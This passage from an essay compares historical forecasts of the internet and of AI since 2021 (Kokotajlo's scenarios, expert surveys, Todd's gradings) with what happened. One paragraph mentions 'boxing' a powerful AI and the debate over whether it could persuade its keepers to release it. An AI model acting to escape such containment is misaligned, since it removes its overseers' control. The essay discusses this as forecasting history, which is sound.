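E-mail's share of traffic also depends on whether the study counted data or packets, the small units in which the network carried data. Three network pioneers told Haigh that e-mail was probably most of the data by the end of 1973, but perhaps not most of the packets. An e-mail of 1,000 characters could travel in fewer than ten packets, while someone typing 1,000 characters to a distant computer might send hundreds of nearly empty ones. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but e-mail clearly grew rapidly. Lukasik recalled that Pentagon auditors reprimanded ARPA for building a communication system, which was another agency's job.

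### Nelson's payments

Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" for linked documents in the 1960s, also designed a way to pay the people who wrote them. As an essay in Communications of the ACM describes it, his system would hold only one logical copy of each file. Anyone could open the file for a tiny payment to whoever had contributed it. Readers would have little reason to copy it because the original would be so cheap. If a page cost a tenth of a cent, its author would earn $1,000 from a million readings.

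Critics objected that few people had anything interesting to say and that nobody would want to read what everyone else wrote. The essay takes the success of social networks as proof that the critics were wrong. They were certainly wrong about how much people would write, but they had a better case about readers, since most posts reach only a small audience. Still, a small audience is enough for some posts, such as a photograph of a new baby.

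Nelson correctly predicted that many people would contribute, but he also expected them to be paid. Most people who post online earn nothing, while the companies that carry their posts sell advertising. The closest large-scale equivalent to his plan may be YouTube, which has shared advertising revenue with some of its contributors since 2007.

### What people predicted in the early 1990s

By the early 1990s, forecasters could try the internet for themselves. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) applied Pool's method to 244 predictions published between 1993 and 1995, mostly in *The New York Times* and *Wired*. Most were too vague to grade, but a few included numbers. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, expected 300 million users by the end of the decade, and Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed a billion by 2000. The internet had about 400 million users in 2000 and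 passed a billion in about 2005. Dave Chalk, an industry expert, predicted that 5 percent of retail purchases would be made online by the end of the decade. In the United States, the share was about 1 percent in 2000 and did not reach 5 percent until about 2012.

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is a much larger collection, with more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people. Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates compiled it in 2003 from nearly 500 publications. According to Elon University, the team spent a month choosing 200 prominent internet figures, then searched for their names for eight months and recorded any predictions they found, including those by people not on the list. Bill Gates and Negroponte are over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions.

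The team did not grade the predictions. WRAL TechWire's *What happens when one holds a mirror to how humanity communicates?* (2012) reported that the project's researchers had found few of them mistaken, but added that some unlikely ones "may yet evolve". Almost no prediction without a date could be judged wrong by that standard. Choosing prominent people in 2003 may also have favoured those who had turned out to be right.

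Elon University's *The Story Behind the 2004 Survey Questions* reports that most commentators expected online communities, easy copying, attacks on networks, more surveillance and better education. Many also expected extremists to find each other. Carlton Fitzpatrick, a branch chief at the US government's training centre for law enforcement, warned in 1995 that distance no longer kept apart people who shared a hatred. Commentators disagreed more about whether the internet would polarise politics.

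#### Advertising

Several people cited in the Elon University database expected advertising to pay for online services. In June 1995 Marc Andreessen, who had helped write the first popular web browser, said that advertising would support directories such as Yahoo, which was then new. He was right, and Google later made a fortune from advertising. Bill Gates misjudged who would get the money when he suggested that advertisers might pay people a nickel or a dollar to look at an advertisement. The publisher Tim O'Reilly thought advertisers would have to offer useful information because readers could leave at any time.

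Justin Hall, an early online diarist, warned in 1995 that companies would send people personalised messages, and wrote, "They will know us, and they will manipulate us." Hall and Andreessen each described part of the business that Google and Facebook later built, but neither described a company that gives away a service, records how people use it and sells advertisers access to those people.

#### False information

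The historian Carla Hesse warned in 1994 that anonymous publishing would leave readers unsure what to believe. A year later, Merrill Morris and Christine Ogan gave an early warning about bots when they described "Mike", a member of a feminist discussion group who turned out to be a computer program. The writer Douglas Rushkoff, by contrast, expected so many readers to check every claim that they would uncover any lie, and he called cyberspace "a truth serum". All three accounts are in Elon University's database.

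By 2017 few people would have agreed with him. Pew Research Center's *Future of Truth and Misinformation* (2017) asked experts whether anyone would find a trusted way to block false stories spread by people and bots. Warnings about false information or monopoly were probably uncommon in the 1990s. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* lists nearly 70 subtopics, including gambling, libel and pornography, but none for false information or monopoly. The Elon team may have filed such warnings under other subtopics.

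#### Large companies

Some people foresaw monopolies, but mostly in the wrong industry. John Monberg, a graduate student, predicted in 1994 the kind of monopoly he already knew. According to Elon University, he argued that cable and telephone companies would merge, control the single wire into each house and shut out competitors. Many Americans have little choice of broadband provider, but the companies that came to dominate search and social media had no wires into people's homes.

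Andreessen, quoted by Book and Frontani, thought the internet too dynamic for any one company to control everything. No company does, but in 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Richard Sclove, a policy specialist they also quote, came closer when he predicted that online shopping would "finish what Wal-Mart started" by closing more small shops. He could reason from what Wal-Mart had already done to towns, without having to imagine a new sort of company.

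### Two sceptics

In February 1995 *Newsweek* published "The Internet? Bah!", an article by Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades. Poynter (2015) called it "breathtakingly off target". Stoll doubted that people would buy books or newspapers online, and said no online database would replace a daily newspaper. Weekday circulation of American newspapers fell from about 58 million in 1995 to about 21 million in 2022. According to Elon University, Stoll also dismissed online shopping because the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople.

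Stoll had good reason to say these things in 1995, when reading a long text on a screen was unpleasant. But he mistakenly treated the lack of certain inventions as a permanent obstacle. Netscape had already begun to build encryption into its browser, and Amazon opened five months after his article. *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (WJC, 2018) notes that Stoll's 1995 book, *Silicon Snake Oil*, said little about the World Wide Web.

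He described online behaviour much better. Gizmodo's *The Internet?* quotes his complaint that when everyone can speak, few people listen, and the result is a cacophony of harassment and anonymous threats. In the book he added that extreme messages often polarised debates. He had been online for twenty years and had probably seen plenty of this himself. His doubts about working from home also held up for a long time. In 2019 fewer than 6 percent of American workers worked mainly from home, although the pandemic tripled that share by 2021.

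In the magazine *Red Herring* in June 1998, the economist Paul Krugman wrongly predicted that the internet's growth would soon slow drastically, and that by 2005 or so it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. He was disputing Metcalfe's law, the claim that a network's value grows with the square of its membership because the number of possible connections grows at roughly that rate. Krugman objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other!"

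Krugman had found a real flaw in Metcalfe's law. Most of the possible connections in a large network are worthless, since nobody wants to write to a million strangers. In 2006 the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and two colleagues proposed a formula under which value grows much more slowly. When a network grows from one million users to two million, its value is multiplied by four under Metcalfe's law and by about 2.1 under their formula. But 2.1 is still more than double, so the average member gains when others join. Krugman's objection therefore gave no reason to expect growth to stop. By 2005 the internet had a billion users, and economists credited information technology with much of a decade-long rise in American productivity growth, though the internet's share is hard to isolate.

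Robert Metcalfe, after whom the law is named, had made an even worse forecast in late 1995, when he predicted in a magazine column listed by Elon University that the internet would collapse in 1996. In 1997 he put the column in a blender and ate it in front of an audience.

### Content and conversation

Krugman had repeated the objection to Nelson's design, and telephone managers had made a similar mistake when they discouraged social calls. In *Content Is Not King* (2001), Odlyzko argued that such mistakes were part of a pattern in which planners overrate content (material that professionals prepare for a large audience) and underrate people's desire to communicate with each other.

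Odlyzko's evidence was mostly about what people paid for. In 1832 newspapers made up as much as 95 percent of the weight of the American mail but brought in no more than 15 percent of its revenue, so letter writers paid for most of the system. In the late 1990s Americans spent less than $10 billion a year on cinema tickets, and the telephone industry took in that much about every two weeks. The comparison leaves out television and publishing, which were much larger than cinemas. Odlyzko also noted that mobile-phone users had taken enthusiastically to text messages but showed little interest in an early service that delivered web content to their phones.

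Companies' plans for the "information highway" fit his argument. In Fortune's *The info highway 17 years later* (2010), a journalist recalls writing a 1993 *Time* cover story about the interactive television that telephone, satellite and cable companies were testing. The journalist had to reconcile their plans with what he was learning about the internet, then a fairly obscure network with fewer than 15 million users. Time Warner ended its best-known trial of interactive television in 1997.

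Independent commentators made this mistake less often. Book and Frontani found that many forecasters expected content to drive the internet's success, but that more predictions were about exchanging ideas than about commerce. The companies may have preferred content because they already knew how to sell it.

Odlyzko's argument is harder to apply now. Video makes up most internet traffic, and hundreds of millions of households pay for streaming. Traffic alone does not refute him, since newspapers also filled the mailbags in 1832. But most people can now send a message at almost no extra cost, so their spending no longer shows how much they value messaging. It is also unclear whether a home video watched by ten million strangers is content or conversation.

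### The score on the five levels

| Level | What forecasters got right | What they got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Licklider and Taylor expected computing to become cheap enough for communication | Bush expected microfilm |
| Use | Bush expected people to follow links; many in the 1990s expected online shopping and banking | Companies expected interactive television; Krugman expected people to have little to say |
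| System | Licklider and Taylor described a network that linked different kinds of computer | Bush's desks had no connections; Metcalfe expected collapse |
| Organisation | Andreessen expected advertising to support directories; Sclove expected online retailers to displace small shops | Nelson expected readers to pay contributors; Monberg expected cable and telephone companies to dominate |
| Institution | Unequal access, surveillance, organised extremism | Rushkoff expected readers to expose lies |

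Forecasting from closer in time clearly helped at the first two levels. Bush wrote 45 years before the web and imagined the wrong machine, whereas by 1995 people could list many of the internet's later uses. Being closer did not obviously help with the system, since Licklider and Taylor described the network well in 1968 and Metcalfe misjudged it badly in 1995. But Taylor had an advantage over most forecasters, because his office was paying for the network he described.

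It also seems to have helped people make predictions about institutions. Commentators in the 1990s foresaw surveillance and organised extremism, which Licklider and Taylor had not discussed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a database of 4,200 statements will contain more good predictions than one article. The later commentators could also see small examples of these problems online.

Being close in time helped forecasters much less with predictions about organisation. Andreessen correctly predicted how Yahoo would make money, but unlike Sclove, who could observe Wal-Mart, he could not observe a company like Google because none existed yet.

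## Forecasts of AI made since 2021 and what happened

AI has changed so quickly since 2021 that we can already check forecasts only a few years old. Several forecasters gave dates and figures, which makes their predictions easier to grade than most of what people wrote about the telephone. They mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Their predictions about society have a more mixed record.

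### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years of AI (Kokotajlo, 2021). He guessed what 2022 would be like, treated that guess as true while he wrote about 2023, and continued in the same way to 2026. He complained that writers of such stories usually choose an ending and then arrange events to reach it.

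The language models of 2021 mainly continued text they were given. Kokotajlo asked what engineers would obviously do next. They could train the models to hold a conversation, then write notes to themselves before answering, and then work in groups where one model gave another a task and a third reviewed the result. He called these groups "bureaucracies". Engineers went on to do all of this. People now call the notes "chain of thought", and the groups resemble today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said he had been lucky to get the story's exact years right.

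*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years:

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

A grader judged 19 of Kokotajlo's 35 predictions correct, but the share fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. We would expect this decline when each year's predictions depend on guesses about the year before. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so another grader might well have reached different totals. For example, the grader considered the prediction that hype about AI would begin to fade in 2024 among the furthest off, while a reader replied that it was exactly right.

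The grader had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, but did not count them separately. Kokotajlo's largest mistake was about society. He expected AI to produce so much propaganda and censorship that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would be using separate versions of the internet. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to favour the left when they moderated posts, and he assumed they would use AI to do more of this until conservatives went elsewhere. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and other companies became less willing to take sides. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI propaganda might still be having a large effect that nobody has measured. That is possible, but the internet has not split as he described.

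He also expected chipmakers to build enough factories to ease the shortage of AI chips in 2024, but it got worse. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid progress in AI tend to underestimate how long physical construction takes. Kokotajlo disagreed and pointed out that he had predicted no self-driving cars. That prediction was too cautious, since Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025.

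Sometimes he was right about what AI would do but wrong about how engineers would achieve it. He thought language models would become capable agents in 2025 by learning to play games, particularly Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and betray each other. An AI was already playing Diplomacy well in 2022. Capable agents did arrive in 2025, but developers had trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. Vannevar Bush had similarly predicted links between documents, but he expected the documents to be stored on microfilm.

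Kokotajlo correctly predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant, but he expected these assistants to play video games with their users. He had not worked out the cost. Processing moving images takes a great deal of computing power, and few customers would pay extra for a companion in *Minecraft*. He told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" about the business. Ithiel de Sola Pool's group had found the same weakness in many forecasts of the telephone.

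His predictions about how people would use chatbots were fairly good. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to them regularly in 2026, and more than a billion do. He also foresaw that people would ask chatbots whether they had feelings, and that companies would at first train them to say no. He thought customers would then push companies towards more interesting answers. Some companies have moved that way, but he now thinks he gave market forces too much weight.

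In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he had just written another scenario with Kokotajlo. Like the early forecasts of the atomic bomb, Kokotajlo's story is well known partly because so much of it came true.

### AI 2027

The new scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025. It describes an imaginary company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research until they produce superintelligence. The scenario includes many numbers so that people can check its forecasts against events.

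They have since graded the scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. For instance, they expected leading AI companies to be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that overall progress during 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category so that these would not dominate the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent. In July 2026 they raised their own figure to about 75 percent, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70 to 90 percent.

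Progress was very uneven. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025. The score rose to only 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

Another result depended on an error in the original forecast. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The forecasters found that progress in the 80 percent time horizon ran at 66 percent of the pace predicted by their published curve, which contained the error, but at 104 percent of the pace predicted by a typical curve from their model.

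A single figure for the pace of progress also doesn't show which predicted events may never happen. The forecasters expected the Chinese government to have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority by mid-2026. As far as they can tell, it has not. They also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they put the lead at no more than two months. They say their largest numerical error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they suspect it was a poor measure.

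The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later. If events fall behind their story, that does not show that events have moved more slowly than they expected. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, gives every earlier year much less, and spreads most of the rest over the following twenty years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median could easily be in the 2030s. A story set in the most likely year will then usually run ahead of events.

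### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Most AI researchers expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded two surveys in which the researcher Katja Grace asked AI experts when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a good high school history essay. When he checked the 2016 answers in 2023, the 352 experts looked remarkably accurate. They had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and they had predicted the right year for the essay.

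Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different experts, and their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median expert predicted, and none arrived on time or later. Some had been reached before the survey began. For example, an AI beat leading poker players in 2019, but the median expert expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five more milestones that the experts had expected to take four to ten years.

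Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task sounded. If people always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, and it happens in 2022, forecasts made in 2016 will look prescient and those made in 2022 will look foolish. The answers partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the median predicted date became three years later. It would have stayed the same if the experts had kept to their original dates, and become six years later if they had repeated the same number of years.

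Even at the device level, the experts in 2022 misjudged the order in which machines would master tasks, as well as the overall speed. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they predicted and the actual order. They expected the video game *Angry Birds* to be among the easiest tasks, but it was still unbeaten when he wrote.

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In 2016 the median expert expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066. By 2022 the median forecast was 2037. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports another survey, from December 2024, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054.

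Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, used its internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved within six months. The previous record was four in a year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted something like this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

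Professional forecasters did not do much better. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, compared his own forecasts and other people's with later events. He included superforecasters, people with exceptional records on questions about politics and world events:

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
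| Todd: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI by end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

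Forecasters were still too cautious in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that began on 20 April, when the best 80 percent time horizon on METR's tests was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but Todd notes that AI reached three hours in April.

There were exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the 2025 AI Digest survey. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81 percent. They underestimated AI companies' total revenue by about half. The heads of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone would have forecast well by expecting what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

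Todd blames some of his own errors on the way test scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent in May 2025, and its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. That is about five doublings in 18 months, or one every three and a half months. The first doubling adds 3 points to the score and the last adds 48. A forecaster who saw the first few doublings and expected the score to keep rising by the same number of points would have predicted far too low a score.

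These results probably exaggerate how much people underestimated AI in general, because developers work hard to raise scores on well-known tests and forecasters tend to ask about measures that are easy to check. But solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades shows more than an ability to do well on tests.

### A world that doesn't fit together

People can forecast a technology well and still describe a world in which nobody reacts to it. Lukas Gloor, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls such a future "incongruent". In his simplest example, from the Covid pandemic, someone predicts hospitals full of dying patients but forgets that people who hear about them will stop going to restaurants. Glenn Seaborg made much the same mistake when he predicted a robot maid but still had the housewife at home all day.

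Gloor thinks he made two such mistakes about AI. He had not expected a chatbot to make large numbers of people worry about AI, which ChatGPT did. He also had not foreseen that companies would sell early general-purpose systems to the public and connect them to the internet. Writers on AI safety used to devote much attention to "boxing", or keeping a powerful system cut off from the outside world, and argued over whether the system could talk its keepers into letting it out. But companies had a strong commercial reason to put their systems online themselves.

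Some people did predict this. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that the owners of a confined AI system would be tempted to let it act freely. Financial traders, for instance, would lose money if a person had to approve every decision. When Sotala pointed this out to Gloor, another reader admitted to owning a book that contained Sotala's argument but never reaching that chapter. So at least part of the problem was that people hadn't read the better forecasts. Boxing also remains partly relevant, because companies still keep some of their strongest models to themselves, including those Alpöge used.

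Gloor suggests that forecasters ask whether the parts of their prediction fit together, perhaps by writing a detailed scenario. This would probably have helped them foresee a change at arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals publish them. On 1 October 2026, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to more than 40,000, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. It called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Neither of Kokotajlo's scenarios predicts anything like this limit.

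The general problem was much easier to foresee than the server, the month and the limit, which it would be unfair to expect anyone to name. If AI lets people write a passable paper in an afternoon, it makes little sense to picture them submitting no more papers than before. Like the merchant of 1500 thinking about free letters, a forecaster could have reasoned this out just from the drop in the work required. There was also an early example in February 2023, when *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, temporarily stopped accepting stories because so many people were sending it work written by chatbots.

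Kokotajlo and colleagues came closer to predicting the fall in computing students. They imagined a chaotic job market for junior programmers in late 2026, because AI could do everything taught in a computer science degree. They did not mention enrolment, but a fall would be a natural result. Undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. It fell by 18 percent over two years, which implies a fall of about 7 percent in 2025. Anyone making a forecast after that first decline could have extended the trend.

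AI may not explain all of it. Graduate computing programmes, which take many foreign students, shrank by 27 percent over the same two years, so changes in immigration policy may have contributed. Students may also have been reacting to a poor job market that had several causes.

Forecasters did well by expecting little change in the economy as a whole. Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that AI would not raise economic growth by 2026, and most of the forecasters Todd looked at expected no large effect on output or jobs so soon. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the previous two years. Kokotajlo deserves more credit than most because he expected capable AI along with ordinary growth, whereas someone who thought AI would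 still be useless in 2026 could also have predicted ordinary growth.

AI may still have contributed to productivity growth, since nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without it. Firms might also be in the early, costly part of a productivity J-curve. Either way, the figure reveals a weakness in Gloor's test. Many people in 2021 would have rejected as incongruent a future in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis while productivity grew at an ordinary rate. A forecaster who checks only whether people will react can easily get the timing wrong, because a student can choose a different degree in a few weeks but a firm may need years to reorganise.

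### Science fiction

Novelists were freer than survey respondents to imagine the people around a machine. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) listed 15 features of how AI developed and scored well-known stories from 0 to 5 on each. Five features cover how people built AI, six cover what it could do, and four cover how people used it. Yu combined each story's scores into an overall score out of 100.

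Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) scored highest, at 65. Its characters spend years teaching digital creatures that learn from reward and correction. The company that sells the creatures collapses, and their owners struggle to pay to move them to newer software. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) scored 61, largely because of a scene where two people grade jokes so that a computer can learn what is funny. Developers now use human ratings to train chatbots in a broadly similar way.

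None of the five highest-ranked stories scored any points for AI that makes research discoveries, a development the researchers also missed. On average, the five did better on how people would use AI than on what it could do. The gap is largest for William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011), about an e-mail program that learns which words get people to agree to a request. It scores 18 out of 20 for use and 3 out of 10 for abilities.

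The ranking is sensitive to how its three criteria are weighted. Yu's published figures fit a formula that gives 40 percent of the score to how people built AI, 35 percent to its abilities and 25 percent to its use. If the three counted equally, *Avogadro Corp* would rise from fifth to second among these five, and Ken Liu's story "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" would fall from second to joint last. The ranking also depends on the judgment of one person, who chose and scored all the stories.

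A more serious limitation is that Yu started with what happened and then looked for stories that resembled it. Among thousands of stories, some will match by chance, and nobody could have known in 2010 which to believe. Yu agrees with Ursula Le Guin that science fiction describes rather than predicts. The scores therefore show only that writers could imagine much of the present, not that they forecast it.

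### Forecasts that nobody can judge yet

Most of the dramatic events in *AI 2027* are still in the future. Its authors now watch for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would find so useful that it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. If events continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, this AI would arrive in mid-2027. Since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, however, the forecasts have covered only what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or company deliberately slows development, a late arrival will not prove them wrong. President Kennedy's warning about nuclear powers had a similar condition, and it is still hard to judge whether he was right.

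Some forecasts for the end of 2026 will still be disputed after that date. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that AI would by then make AI software research 1.9 times as fast. There is no agreed way to measure this. METR estimated the gain for programming alone at between 4 and 20 percent, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in its study. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast. Research also speeds up less than programming does, because researchers still have to wait for computing power.

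Predictions about whole professions will take much longer to check. The researchers whose median forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116 could still be right, although AI's progress in mathematics is a reason to doubt how well they predict timing.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) handles this problem better than most gradings. It covers eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from 2024 that forecast artificial general intelligence by 2027. Its author judged three to be on track and one clearly wrong, and left the other four open or called them too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade, and this error matters for the essays' argument about competition between countries. The author also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

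## What forecasters get right and what they miss

In the seven cases from the printing press to AI, somebody usually forecast at least part of the change in systems, in organisation and in institutions. Forecasts of devices and their uses were more often complete, though, and forecasts of organisation were the worst.

In the table, "foreseen" means somebody described the main changes at that level in writing before they happened. "Partly foreseen" means somebody described some of them, but no known forecast described others that mattered about as much. "Missed" means people made forecasts at that level and none described the main change. Timing doesn't affect these ratings, because a forecaster can be right about what will happen and wrong about when, as the electrical engineers of 1900 were.

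| Case | Device | Use | System | Organisation | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Foreseen | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen |
| Telephone | Foreseen | Foreseen | Foreseen | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen |
| Electric power in factories | Foreseen | Foreseen | Partly foreseen | Foreseen | No forecast found |
| Atomic energy | Foreseen | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen | Missed | Foreseen |
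| Whole societies (1930 and 1967) | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen | Foreseen | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen |
| Internet | Foreseen | Foreseen | Foreseen | Partly foreseen | Foreseen |
| AI since 2021 | Foreseen | Foreseen | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen | Missed |

Forecasters foresaw the main changes in 10 of the 14 cells for device and use. For the other three levels, they foresaw the main changes in only 6 of the 20 cells where anyone made a forecast, but they missed them completely in just two. The 6 includes some close calls. None of the engineers who foresaw the rearranged factory predicted the assembly line, and nobody in the internet's early decades seems to have described a machine that ranks pages. If these omissions count as serious, the 6 becomes a 4.

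The marking is also generous, because it counts a forecast as right if even one person made it correctly. Elon University's database alone holds thousands of statements about the internet, and someone reading them in 1995 could not have known which to believe. A stricter table would record what the best-informed people generally expected. The telephone's use would then count as a miss, since the companies expected people to use it for errands and urgent messages. Forecasts of AI's abilities would also score worse, because most researchers expected its successes in mathematics to come decades later than they did. Both changes would lower the score for device and use, so the gap between the levels might shrink.

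Forecasters who did well on organisation and institutions had clear advantages. The engineers could visit a few factories that already used individual motors, and the internet's critics had seen harassment and extremism online. The people who foresaw the nuclear arms race had no such examples, but they could reason from the bomb's enormous power and the familiar fears of a few governments.

Forecasters missed some changes because they depended on a further invention, such as copyright or the platform company. But other changes they missed had already begun. People were already gossiping by telephone while managers told them to stop, and married women were already taking paid jobs when Glenn Seaborg predicted that the housewife of 2000 would have a robot maid.

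### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

One explanation is that forecasters imagine the technology changing but assume everything else will stay the same. Seaborg did this with the household. AT&T did it when it estimated demand for video meetings from the business trips people were already taking, and Louis Bell did it when he compared the cost of turning the same factory shafts by steam and by electricity.

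Assuming that a new technology will leave everything else unchanged is often a good way to forecast its first few years. The first mill owner to buy a motor kept his existing shafts, and forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on economic growth by 2026 have been right so far. The method fails once enough people have adopted the technology for others to rearrange their lives or businesses around it. A forecaster therefore has to judge when that will happen, and the cases suggest that people are bad at predicting the timing.

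Accounting for how society will react does not guarantee a better forecast, however. Daniel Kokotajlo considered how people would respond to censorship by AI, but he wrongly expected America to end up with two internets. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did much better when they asked how Britain could answer a German bomb, but they had to consider the choices of only two governments, not those of millions of people and several companies as Kokotajlo did.

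### Choices that depend on other people's choices

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", think forecasting is hard mainly because so many people are involved. In a passage quoted in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, they describe the social effects of cars and social media as "emergent effects of complex interactions between technology and people", and say such effects are seldom predictable from the logic of the technology alone.

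Forecasting can also be easier when it covers large numbers of people, because their individual quirks mostly cancel out if they decide independently. This may be one reason Keynes could forecast total output without naming a single invention. The quirks do not cancel out when each person's decision depends on what others have done.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 work on such thresholds to explain why revolutions surprise people. The idea applies equally to telephones. Suppose a town has 100 merchants. The first will get a telephone whatever happens, the second will get one after one other merchant has, the third after two others have, and so on. All 100 end up with telephones. In an otherwise identical town, the second merchant waits until two others have telephones. Only the first merchant there gets one, because nobody else's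 condition is met. A survey taken beforehand would have shown almost no difference between the two towns.

Real towns are less fragile than this, partly because a telephone company can give the second merchant a free trial. But the example shows that a forecaster could know nearly everything about what people want and still be badly wrong about what they will do.

This explanation fits the organisation column best. The one success in that column is the rearranged factory, which an owner could order alone. The fifteen-hour week needed employers, workers and their neighbours to change together, and a platform company is of little use to sellers until buyers join. The explanation also fits the success with nuclear deterrence, which depended on very few decision-makers. It fits the telephone managers less well. They misjudged what millions of customers wanted to do, but those customers had already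 made their choice, and the managers could have learned of it by listening to them.

### Imagining by adapting what is known

A third explanation is that people imagine something new by starting from the nearest familiar thing. In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine and draw animals from another planet. Most of the creatures were "structured by properties that are typical of animals on earth" (quoted in *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*), such as matching left and right sides, sense organs such as eyes, and limbs. When Ward specified that the creature had feathers, people who said they had been thinking of birds were more likely to give it other birdlike features. He found the same reliance on earthly animals in science fiction.

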